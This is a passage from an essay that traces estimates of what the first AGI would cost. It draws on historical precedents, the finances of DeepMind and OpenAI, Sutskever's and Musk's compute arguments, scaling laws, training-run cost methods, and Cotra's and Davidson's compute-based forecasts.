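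But the models get those abilities from a huge amount of text written by millions of people, which fits Hanson's view that ability depends on accumulated content. He expected people to build up that content piece by piece and trade it. Much of it turned out to be on the internet, and even a small project can copy a good deal of it. The expensive part is training, because the model has to process so much text. Later developers spent their money on chips to extract knowledge from that text instead of paying people to type it in, as Cyc had done.

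The short leads held by AI projects also support Hanson, who predicted that leaked information and shared standards would keep competitors close together. Open models have matched the frontier in less than a year, according to Epoch AI, and no project has used a private insight to leave all the others permanently behind. Research spending also fits his view, since the companies that Denain and Wu examined spent far more on experiments than on final training runs. We would expect this if progress takes many small discoveries, although it could also mean that researchers are searching inefficiently for a few large ones.

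Yudkowsky's premise about recursion is still unresolved. It concerns what happens when AI systems do the research, which comes after the middle stage. Slow and expensive progress to that point would not refute him, but it would mean that the project able to outpace the rest of the world had already spent far more than $100 million. Anyone defending a small project on his grounds must also argue that a different method would need much less compute, as Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has since done.

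### Moon landings, genomes and aeroplanes

Another way to guess the cost of AGI is to look at what other great firsts cost, without considering how AGI might work. *I know when the Singularity will occur*, a post on LessWrong, declares that Google has already won the race. It cites Google's computing capacity, its skill at running programs on thousands of machines, its staff and its data, including a huge library of scanned books. In the discussion, the post's author asked how much capital would probably fund the first AI of average human ability. The answer was a large amount, because large investments had also produced similarly ambitious firsts, such as the Moon landing and the first human genome. Nobody in the 1990s invented cheap sequencing and read the genome alone, though a very clever person could have.

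The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion, before adjusting for inflation, and the public Human Genome Project had a budget of about $3 billion. A private competitor, Celera, used a faster method and spent roughly a tenth as much, though it also drew on the public project's data. Even with the better method, the work cost far more than one clever person could afford.

The Wright brothers are a counterexample. They later estimated that developing their first powered aeroplane cost about $1,000. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the War Department alone, and his machine fell into the Potomac for the second time nine days before the Wrights flew in December 1903. People had been trying to fly for centuries, so it is hard to deny that powered flight was ambitious. We tend to judge ambition partly by cost, so a list of "similarly ambitious" projects will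 contain mostly expensive ones.

A more useful question is why these projects cost what they did. The Wrights could learn most of what they needed from kites, gliders and a simple wind tunnel made from a wooden box and a fan. Testing a small wing let them predict how a large one would behave, so mistakes cost little. Sequencing a human genome means reading about three billion letters, and better methods lower the cost of reading each letter but not the number of letters. A Moon landing requires a rocket that can go the whole way, and the equipment for that journey is enormous.

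Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938 with apparatus that fitted on a table. The Manhattan Project then spent an enormous amount of money turning the discovery into a bomb, much of it on separating and producing fissile material. In 1945, someone could have credited the breakthrough to either small groups or large ones.

AGI may follow the same course, with a small group finding the principle and a large one paying to make it work. Training language models, like sequencing the first human genome, involves a great deal of repetitive work, which supports the base-rate argument. This support is not conclusive, because a different method might need less of that work. The argument also concerns only the first AGI. Reading a human genome now costs well under $1,000, so the high price of the first one did not indicate what later ones would cost.

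### Counting developers

Tomasik does not put a dollar figure on an AGI project, but he compares it with other software. IBM's Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, took about 15 people about four years to build, and he repeats a rumour that it cost $50 million to $150 million. That is at least twice Goertzel's American budget for an artificial toddler, although Watson only answered quiz questions. The rumour may be wrong, however. Fifteen people working for four years is 60 person-years, so even the lower figure is more than $800,000 per person-year. If the rumour is right, the total must include much more than salaries.

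Watson's team also relied on tools that millions of other people had developed, and Watson was a much smaller advance than AGI would be. Tomasik thought that thousands of people worked on Microsoft Office, which is far simpler than a mammal's brain. He guessed that the world would have well over 10,000 AI developers by the time AI reached human level, a figure that covers the whole field rather than one project. He thought a main disagreement between those who expect AI to take off suddenly and those who expect gradual change was how many people a large leap in intelligence would require.

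Headcount was a poor guide to cost. By the estimate given earlier, GPT-4 took the equivalent of about 57 full-time people, less than twice as many as Goertzel wanted for his AI toddler and far fewer than work on Office. Goertzel was therefore roughly right about how many people could build a remarkable AI system, but he had set aside less than $1 million a year for machines, and GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million. Tomasik had warned that computing power was a severe limit. He took this as a reason to expect slow progress, putting his median date for human-level AI about 90 years away, and gave less weight to the possibility that investors would buy more computing power.

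## How the laboratories came to ask for billions a year, 2010 to 2019

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence. That year Goertzel put the cost of his AI toddler at $5 million a year, and DeepMind started on less. In its first year it lost £293,373 and had £1.85 million in the bank from shares and a loan. It lost £2 million over the next fifteen months. In 2013 it lost £6.6 million and finished the year with £32 million in cash, according to its filed accounts (DeepMind, 2014).

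DeepMind had probably raised about £41 million (somewhat over $60 million) before Google bought it in 2014, judging by its losses plus its remaining cash. This estimate is rough because it ignores equipment and unpaid bills. By December 2013 DeepMind had published the first version of its Atari program, which learned seven games. The company had lost less than £9 million (about $14 million) by then, so a small project was the first to show that one learning method could master several quite different games. Playing seven video games is a long way from AGI, but the strongest version of the claim that a small project could reach AGI depends on examples like this one.

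Google paid a reported £400 million for DeepMind, according to Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* (2017). DeepMind's *Audited Financial Statements* show administrative expenses of £38.2 million in 2014 and £54.2 million in 2015. Its cumulative spending passed $100 million during 2015, before its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. By 2019 its yearly expenses were £717 million, nearly 19 times those of 2014.

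Google and its parent company, Alphabet, paid for this growth. DeepMind's revenue, nearly all of it from work for other parts of the group, covered only part of its costs. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (2019) reported that DeepMind owed more than a billion dollars at the end of 2018. In 2019 a Google company in Ireland waived £1.1 billion in loans and interest that DeepMind owed it.

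Most of the money went on people. DeepMind had about 700 employees in 2017 (Business Insider India, *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions*, 2018). In 2019 it had around 1,000, and staff and related costs reached £468 million (The Standard, *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*, 2020). The accounts may understate the cost of computing. DeepMind's £41.1 million management fee in 2016 covered buildings as well as computer systems, and an outside customer might have paid Google more for the same machines.

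### A billion dollars pledged

Google's purchase worried Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and in December 2015 he and others announced OpenAI as a non-profit competitor. Two of the other founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them that this would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not give. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), a post published after Musk sued, describes these events. OpenAI received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

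Musk put his contribution at about $38 million, including office rent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* support the overall total, listing $130.5 million in contributions from 2016 to 2019, about 13 per cent of the pledge. The founders' first target was much closer to what donors gave.

The table compares the two organisations' yearly costs. OpenAI's salaries include executive pay, and DeepMind's staff costs include items such as travel.

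| Year | DeepMind: costs | Staff | Loss | OpenAI: costs | Salaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £164 million | £105 million | £124 million | $11.2 million | $6.7 million |
| 2017 | £334 million | £200 million | £302 million | $28.7 million | $14.6 million |
| 2018 | £568 million | £398 million | £470 million | $51.5 million | $13.2 million |
| 2019 | £717 million | £468 million | £477 million | work moved to a new company | |

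In 2016 OpenAI spent a sixth of its budget on pay for its research director, Ilya Sutskever. In 2018 salaries made up only about a quarter of its costs.

According to its tax filings, OpenAI spent a total of $91.5 million from 2016 to 2018, so it was still a small project at the end of 2018. By then it had beaten leading professionals at a restricted version of a complicated video game and released GPT-1, the first of the language models that led to ChatGPT. GPT-1 used a network design that Google researchers had published the year before, so OpenAI did not have to pay to develop it.

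The total may also be too low. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, Brockman testified that OpenAI's computing had cost roughly $30 million in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). The filing for that year leaves only about $14 million for everything except salaries. Brockman may have misremembered or included computing that suppliers donated or discounted. If his figure is right and the filing left out the difference, OpenAI's total had passed $100 million by the end of 2018.

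### Why the estimate rose

When OpenAI began, the best-known success in the field had cost very little. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a neural network called AlexNet to recognise objects in photographs. Training took five to six days on two video-game graphics cards, which cost about $500 each. In that year's main competition, AlexNet's five best guesses did not include the correct label for 15 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. The three did not have to pay for the training pictures, because other researchers had already collected and labelled more than a million.

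In February 2016 Sutskever still thought people mattered more than machines. Musk had written to him that the remaining problems didn't "sound super hard". Sutskever replied that several of them were unsolved, and that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". He thought slow computers might also be an obstacle, but said nobody could tell. He wrote that large clusters of machines were worth having, but that top people produced the powerful ideas. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

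Sixteen months later he had changed his mind. OpenAI was training a program to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight each other. Each experiment already needed more than 1,000 processor cores, even though it used a simplified version with one player on each side. In an update to Musk and Brockman on 12 June 2017, Sutskever explained why he now considered computing so important.

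A large cluster can run many experiments at once or one big experiment quickly. At first, researchers could not get many graphics chips (GPUs) to work together efficiently on a single experiment, so Google's large clusters only let it run more small ones. Sutskever did not think this was a great advantage over university groups, which could still compete. Then several groups learned to combine hundreds of GPUs, which let a big cluster run an experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time. He estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. He attributed 95 per cent of progress to running big experiments quickly, but did not explain how he arrived at that figure.

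If Sutskever was right, AlexNet is weak evidence about what small groups could do later. The Toronto group's small budget hardly mattered in 2012, because a rich competitor could not have bought a much larger experiment at any reasonable price, whereas by 2017 it could have.

On 12 July Sutskever gave a price. He wrote that there was "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware", with spending rising exponentially each year. OpenAI's later account describes the same conclusion as "billions of dollars per year". The two figures sound different but are compatible. For the coming year, Sutskever wanted to increase OpenAI's GPUs from 600 to 5,000, which he thought would cost at most $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run. He expected a real chance of AGI in six to eight years. If purchases start at $12 million and grow by a factor g each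 year, then after N years:

total = $12 million × (gᴺ − 1) ÷ (g − 1)

For the total to reach $10 billion in six years, annual spending must grow by a factor of about 3.6 each year, reaching $7.3 billion in the last year. Over eight years, the factor is about 2.4 and spending reaches $5.8 billion in the last year. A total of $10 billion therefore meant spending several billion dollars a year near the end, even though a small project could easily have afforded the first step.

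Sutskever did not show how he arrived at $10 billion. OpenAI writes only that its founders began calculating "how much compute an AGI might plausibly require". His email gives general reasons for expecting a large sum. He argued that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of what they are testing when runs are longer and just use a bigger model when runs are shorter. The speed of the hardware therefore limits which breakthroughs are possible in a given year. He compared AI to particle physics, where cleverness cannot make up for an accelerator that is too small.

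Sutskever still thought that AGI needed several missing ideas, such as how to use knowledge of one thing to learn another and how to make a system curious. But he expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in a week or so. He thought recognising a right idea took a great deal of computing, although his own best-known idea had needed only two graphics cards.

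The physics comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists can calculate the energy at which a particle should appear, but nobody could calculate how much compute AGI needs. A rule drawn from past breakthroughs also leaves out ideas that would have worked on small machines but nobody tried.

The estimate also depended on a forecast about chips. Sutskever expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, or at least 10,000 times faster in all. The leading chip of 2017 had a peak speed of about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the one released in 2022 reached about 10¹⁵, only eight times as much. If his guess about the amount of computing needed was right, it would have cost more than a thousand times what he allowed for. In the same email, he wrongly predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years and that adversarial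 examples, slightly altered pictures that fool a neural network, would stop being a problem by the end of August. He was right that convincing chatbots were coming, but they took about five years rather than the three he predicted.

So the $10 billion was a guess by a very well-informed person. OpenAI had better evidence that larger experiments had become possible and useful, because it could watch its Dota program improve as it added machines. That evidence justified asking for more GPUs, but OpenAI could not use it to work out how many GPUs AGI would take.

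### Disagreements and interests

In the published emails, the founders disagreed about when they would need the money and whether anyone would provide it, but none argued that AGI would be cheap. Brockman wrote in his private notes on 6 November 2017 that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster" (OpenAI, *The truth Elon left out*, 2026). OpenAI spent about a third of that amount in 2018.

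According to the same notes, Musk thought that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw a $10 billion figure. The founders considered an initial coin offering, a public sale of newly created digital tokens, but both sides dropped the idea by the end of January 2018. Musk instead proposed making OpenAI part of Tesla, which would have immediately given it a billion-dollar budget. The other founders refused, and he left the board in February.

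On 17 December 2018, Altman wrote to Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew quickly. In an email dated 26 December and reproduced by OpenAI, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google at zero unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." A separate collection, *OpenAI Email Archives*, contains emails from OpenAI's posts and the court case, each of which its compiler checked against the original.

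Musk was writing about what it took to keep up with Google, although his sentence has become the best-known statement of what AGI costs. DeepMind alone spent about $750 million in 2018, and Google also had other AI researchers and designed its own chips. "Billions per year" was a sensible estimate of the cost of competing with that. It is weak evidence of what AGI would cost if nobody were racing, and it would have been higher if Google had chosen to spend more.

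The people making these estimates also had money at stake. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions about the new company. In his journal that year Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" By 2026 his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Musk had wanted a majority of the shares, and merging OpenAI with Tesla would have helped his own company. A high cost estimate helped all three, because a non-profit living on donations could not raise billions.

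The founders probably did not invent the argument about computing to justify a for-profit company. Sutskever explained the need for larger experiments on 12 June, and the earliest published message about changing OpenAI's legal structure is from 13 July, the day after he named $10 billion. But he was asking OpenAI's largest donor for ten times as many GPUs, so he probably did not give the most cautious estimate.

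Musk later withheld money during the talks. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury in 2026 that Musk had stopped quarterly donations of $5 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs. OpenAI was short of money in late 2017 partly because its founders were quarrelling, regardless of what AGI would eventually cost.

The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. WTOP News' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026) notes that Musk and Altman did agree that building AI takes enormous amounts of money. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either man's testimony alone, since each had reason to contradict the other. By the time they testified, both were running companies that were raising billions for AI.

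### How fast the largest runs were growing

In October 2017, soon after Sutskever's email, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Its strongest version trained for 40 days. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero had used more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. From these and other well-known systems, OpenAI concluded in 2018 that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012.

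Doubling every 3.4 months means growing about 11.5-fold a year. Chips were improving much more slowly, so most of the growth had to come from paying to use more chips for longer. The trend appeared to confirm that anyone who wanted to stay at the frontier would soon need billions.

Later measurements gave a slower rate. Epoch AI, with data on many more systems, found that training compute had doubled about every six months, or quadrupled every year. OpenAI's sample was small, and AlphaGo Zero, near the end of the period it covered, had used far more compute than most systems of its time. Compute could also grow unusually fast in the years after AlexNet, because a developer who starts with $1,000 of equipment can multiply the budget by a thousand without needing a rich investor.

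The two rates give very different results after a few years. At OpenAI's rate, the largest training run of mid-2022 would have used over 100,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained at about that time, used roughly 100 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, by the usual estimates. Extrapolating the 2018 trend would therefore have correctly predicted that compute would keep growing, but greatly overestimated how much developers would soon have to spend.

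Sutskever had expected the five-player version of Dota to need experiments at least ten times larger than the early ones. In 2018 OpenAI trained its five-player system on 128,000 processor cores and 256 GPUs, more than a hundred times as many cores as it used in the experiments of June 2017. In April 2019 the system beat the world champions in a version of the game with a reduced choice of characters. The project's success supports Sutskever's claim that bigger experiments bring better results. OpenAI was spending about $50 million a year in total during most of the work, and the whole project cost far less than he expected AGI to cost.

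### A company that could raise the money

In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that the people he had spoken to had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. OpenAI had told the tax authorities in 2016 that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies or for commercial products, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. But in March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a company that capped its investors' profits. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit, which kept control. OpenAI said in its tax filing for that year that the purpose was to rapidly increase its investment in "compute and talent".

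Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July. OpenAI had told Microsoft that its systems would become far more powerful with more data and computing. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that most people at the company had been very sceptical of OpenAI's claims. Microsoft was also looking for a way to compete with Google. Scott said OpenAI wanted "very capital-intensive projects", such as giant data centres full of expensive computers.

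At OpenAI's 2018 rate of spending, $1 billion would have lasted nineteen years. By 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in the company, a sum Musk's lawyer cited, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

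## The price of one training run, 2020 to 2024

In January 2020, six months after Microsoft's investment, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and found that performance improved along a smooth curve as compute grew. Developers could use the curve to predict how much a larger budget would improve a model before they spent the money, whereas Sutskever had only a general argument about experiments when he asked for more GPUs in 2017.

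### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Researchers sum up its errors in a number called the loss, which falls as the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss L follows a power law in compute C, provided the developer chooses a suitable model size:

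L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

Researchers find the constant C₀ by fitting the curve to their experiments. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. The small exponent makes improvement predictable but means it takes large increases in compute. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with separate terms for N, the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and D, the number of tokens in the training text:

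L = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable, and A and B are constants. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, so C = 6 × N × D. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can then calculate the best model size and number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, took only slightly more compute and performed better.

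According to the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI used a scaling law to accurately predict the model's final loss from test models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. At the prices worked out below, the largest of those test models would have cost about $10,000 to train. A company that wanted to spend ten times its last budget could now tell investors roughly what loss to expect.

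These curves let a small group learn a good deal about a method from a few cheap runs, which show how fast it improves with size. But the forecast depends on the slope of the curve, and a small error in the slope matters more the further the forecast extends. If the true exponent is 0.055 instead of 0.05, then after a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, the loss is as low as an exponent of 0.05 would give with 2.5 times as much compute. Two methods that look alike in small tests can therefore differ a lot in value at full size, and a method that does worse in small tests can turn out to be better.

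A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but nobody knows how low the loss would have to be for a model to count as AGI. OpenAI could also predict GPT-4's success on some programming problems, but it reported that other abilities were hard to forecast. Developers could use these predictions to plan their next model, but they needed another way to estimate how much compute AGI would take.

### From operations to dollars

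OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. Outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At 35 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, Denain and Wu's formula gives:

chip-hours = 2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 3,600) = 51 million

cost = 51 million × $2 = about $100 million

A single chip would take about 5,800 years to complete this run. The price is proportional to the hourly rate for chips and inversely proportional to utilisation, so the same run would cost about $140 million at 25 per cent utilisation, or $50 million at $1 per chip-hour.

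Cottier and colleagues estimate an amortised cost of $40 million for the same run. They start with the 2020 price of an A100, $15,000, and multiply it by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network that joins the servers, which comes to about $30,600 per chip. At that price, the $800 million of hardware they attribute to GPT-4 would be about 26,000 chips, enough to finish 51 million chip-hours in about 82 days.

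By the time the run started in 2022, better chips had made an A100 less valuable. On their assumptions each chip, with its share of the server and network, was worth about $17,400 by then. It was losing value at a rate of about 32 per cent a year, and the run took 5,800 chip-years:

hardware = $17,400 × 0.32 × 5,800 = about $32 million

Electricity adds perhaps $3 million, if each chip, including its share of the server and cooling, draws 0.7 kilowatts and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total is slightly below the paper's $40 million because the paper uses a different estimate of the chip-hours.

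So the developer who owns the chips pays about 80 cents per chip-hour, while a customer who rents them pays $2. The rent has to cover the data centre, maintenance, idle hours, interest on the money used to buy the chips, and a profit. The amortised figure leaves out most of this, including the interest and the data centre. Rental estimates can also be too high, because large customers negotiate lower prices. When Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes, some were well below the published prices, so for most estimates they used the cheaper rate that customers get for a three-year commitment.

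The amortised and rental methods could be checked against reported costs for only two models. The final run of BLOOM, an open model built by an international group of researchers, seems to have cost about $1.2 million. The amortised method gave somewhat less than $1 million and the rental method $2 million. For OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to reproduce GPT-3, the cost inferred from the training log is $1.98 million, while the amortised method gave $0.7 million and the rental method $1.5 million. Both amortised estimates were too low, as was the rental estimate for OPT-175B.

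A small project cannot buy $800 million of hardware and sell it afterwards, so it has to rent. Renting the hardware for GPT-4's final run would have cost it around $100 million, leaving nothing in its budget for experiments or salaries.

### Forty-one models

To measure how fast costs were rising, Cottier and colleagues began with a database of 796 notable AI systems. They kept the 276 that were published between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had an estimate of training compute. From these they chose the 41 that were among the ten most compute-intensive models when they came out. They also collected 52 purchase prices and 90 rental prices for hardware.

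Besides the amortised and rental methods, the paper uses a third that covers the whole development of a model, including experiments and staff. It applies this method to only four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

The amortised cost of a final run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90 per cent interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. The rental method, which could be applied to only 36 models, gave a factor of 2.5. The growth rate is much more reliable than the estimated price of any one model. For a model trained on GPUs, the true amortised cost could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, which for GPT-4 means $12 million to $160 million.

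Google's models are even harder to price, because Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and has never sold them. Cottier and colleagues estimated what a TPU costs to make and what an equally fast GPU would sell for, then chose a value in between, about $5,000 per TPU. Excluding the models trained on TPUs raises the estimated growth in costs to about threefold a year. Because Google's cheaper in-house chips lower the average, costs may have risen faster than the overall rate for developers who buy from Nvidia.

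Chips made up 44 per cent of the cost of the average final training run, other server parts 29 per cent, the network between servers 17 per cent and electricity 9 per cent. The cost of a model's whole development also includes research staff, who accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the total. Hardware accounted for 47 to 64 per cent and electricity for 2 to 6 per cent. If stock given to employees is excluded, the staff share falls to 19 to 33 per cent and the hardware share rises to 61 to 76 per cent.

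The hardware cost of developing the model rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4. Dividing these figures by hardware's share of the total cost gives a total of roughly $6 million to $9 million for GPT-3 and $140 million to $190 million for GPT-4. The GPT-3 total is especially uncertain because it is hard to say what OpenAI equity was worth to its staff at the time. GPT-3 is a good example of what a small project can do, since it showed that a language model could pick up a new task from a few examples and cost far less than $100 million to develop. But OpenAI had almost certainly spent more than $100 million in total by 2020, and its earlier work had taught its researchers much of what they needed for GPT-3. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million even without counting earlier work.

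### A billion dollars by 2027

Cottier and colleagues extended the trend from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027:

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 = about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027

Their interval for the growth rate implies a cost between $560 million and $2.3 billion. They concluded that only a few large companies and governments would be able to pay. Electricity might also become a limit. The chips that trained Gemini Ultra needed about 35 megawatts, and if the trend continues, a single run would need a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, in 2028.

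In April 2024 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on one training run that year, about five times what the trend implies for the end of 2024. Later data make that look too high, at least for models that were released. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching that threshold costs $120 million to $560 million, and the trend gives about $215 million for that month. Amodei may have been counting experiments, or a run whose model was released later or not at all.

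Epoch AI also projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The forecast of a billion-dollar training run can't be tested against a named model, because as of October 2026 no public compute estimate was available for a closed frontier model from that year.

### Cotra's brain-based requirements

If scaling laws cannot show how much compute AGI needs, forecasters need another basis for their estimates. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), used biology. She forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's outline, her model treats compute as the main bottleneck. It estimates how much compute a transformative model would have needed with the methods of 2020, and when somebody will be able to afford that much.

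Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's figure. She also estimated the compute needed to train a comparable machine:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the compute the model needs for one second of thinking at human speed. She set it at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expected an engineered model to be less efficient. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The expression in brackets is the number of training examples, with K and α taken from experiments on how much data larger models need. H is the length of one example, the number of seconds the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well.

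H was her largest uncertainty. Someone can judge a prediction of the next word at once, but it may take months to learn whether a research plan was good. The compute requirement is proportional to H, so raising H from one second to one year multiplies it by about 30 million. Her middle estimates for a brain-like network ran from 10³¹ FLOP for short examples to 10³⁸ for long ones.

Cotra gave each of six hypotheses a probability and reserved some for the possibility that all six were too low.

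| Hypothesis | What sets the requirement | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computing a brain does while a person grows up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network trained on examples lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The brain-like network with examples lasting hours or days | 30% |
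| Long horizon | The brain-like network with examples lasting months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | The computing done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | 10% |

A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does about 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty years. A developer can buy that much computation for a few million dollars, so a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would be cheap to train. Cotra thought this human-lifetime hypothesis unlikely because AI systems usually need many more examples than people do to learn a similar skill. For evolution, she estimated a far larger total of about 10⁴¹ FLOP, based on 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second over a billion years.

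Cotra also lowered the probability that transformative AI would need relatively little compute. In 2019 DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, with about 10²³ FLOP, at a cost of around $1 million. Cotra argued that if that much compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it, or at least be making a lot of money from something close to it. She ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of anything up to 10²⁷, which would cost $1.2 billion to $5.6 billion at Denain and Wu's rates. This removed about 30 per cent of the probability from the human-lifetime hypothesis and 10 per cent from the short-horizon one.

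That is a sensible argument about methods that every company already knew, but it does not cover a method that only one group has found, which is what people who believe in a small project usually have in mind. Cotra's model is therefore little use as evidence against them, because it is built on the assumption that a cheap route was unlikely.

Cotra turned her estimates of the computing needed to train transformative AI into dates by forecasting how fast better methods would reduce that amount, how fast computing would get cheaper and how much somebody would pay. She capped the spending at 1 per cent of the GDP of the world's largest economy, or about $300 billion today. Her median date for transformative AI was in the early 2050s.

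### Davidson's feedback loop

Cotra's model left out the help that AI systems might give with building their successors. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added it. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, works with "effective compute", the product of three quantities:

effective compute = quality of methods × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest run

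If methods become ten times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten from 2020. In the simulation, AI systems gradually take over research on methods and chips, which makes both improve faster. They also enlarge the economy, which provides more money for training.

Davidson mainly asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate a fifth of the world's cognitive work to all of it. His best guess was that this needs 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible. In a simple version of his model without help from AI, effective compute grows about threefold a year and the step takes eight years. The full simulation gives five years with his best guesses, and a median of three when he varies the inputs.

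Davidson used the same range of requirements as Cotra, but his median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than hers. His date is earlier partly because he estimates that automating a fifth of cognitive work could add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy, which would give companies both the income and the motive to pay for far larger runs. In his simulation, the price of the last step hardly matters to a developer that has already reached the step before it, but a small project with nothing to sell would not have this income.

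### What a requirement costs

Davidson's central scenario assumes a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods. At Denain and Wu's rates, even 10³⁰ FLOP would cost $1.2 trillion to $5.6 trillion, several times what the whole AI industry spends in a year. 10³⁶ FLOP would cost a million times as much, or more than 10,000 years of the world's economic output.

Uncertainty about chips and rents changes these prices by a factor of about five. The choice between the two compute requirements, both well inside Cotra's range, changes them by a factor of a million. Better data on chip prices would therefore barely narrow an estimate of what AGI costs. Narrowing it much further would require knowing how much compute AGI needs, and nobody has a way to measure that before AGI exists.

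Both sums assume that methods stopped improving in 2020, so neither is a forecast of what anyone will pay. How much methods have improved since then matters a great deal, and Cotra made her largest mistake in estimating it.

### Where the inputs went wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's inputs with what happened. It draws on a 2025 review of Davidson's model by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and the price of computing fairly well, but they underestimated how quickly better methods would cut the compute needed for a given result. They expected a factor of about 1.3 a year, and the measured factor was 3. Over ten years, that gap compounds to a factor of more than 4,000. Both also made a smaller error by ignoring that developers would train each model for longer.

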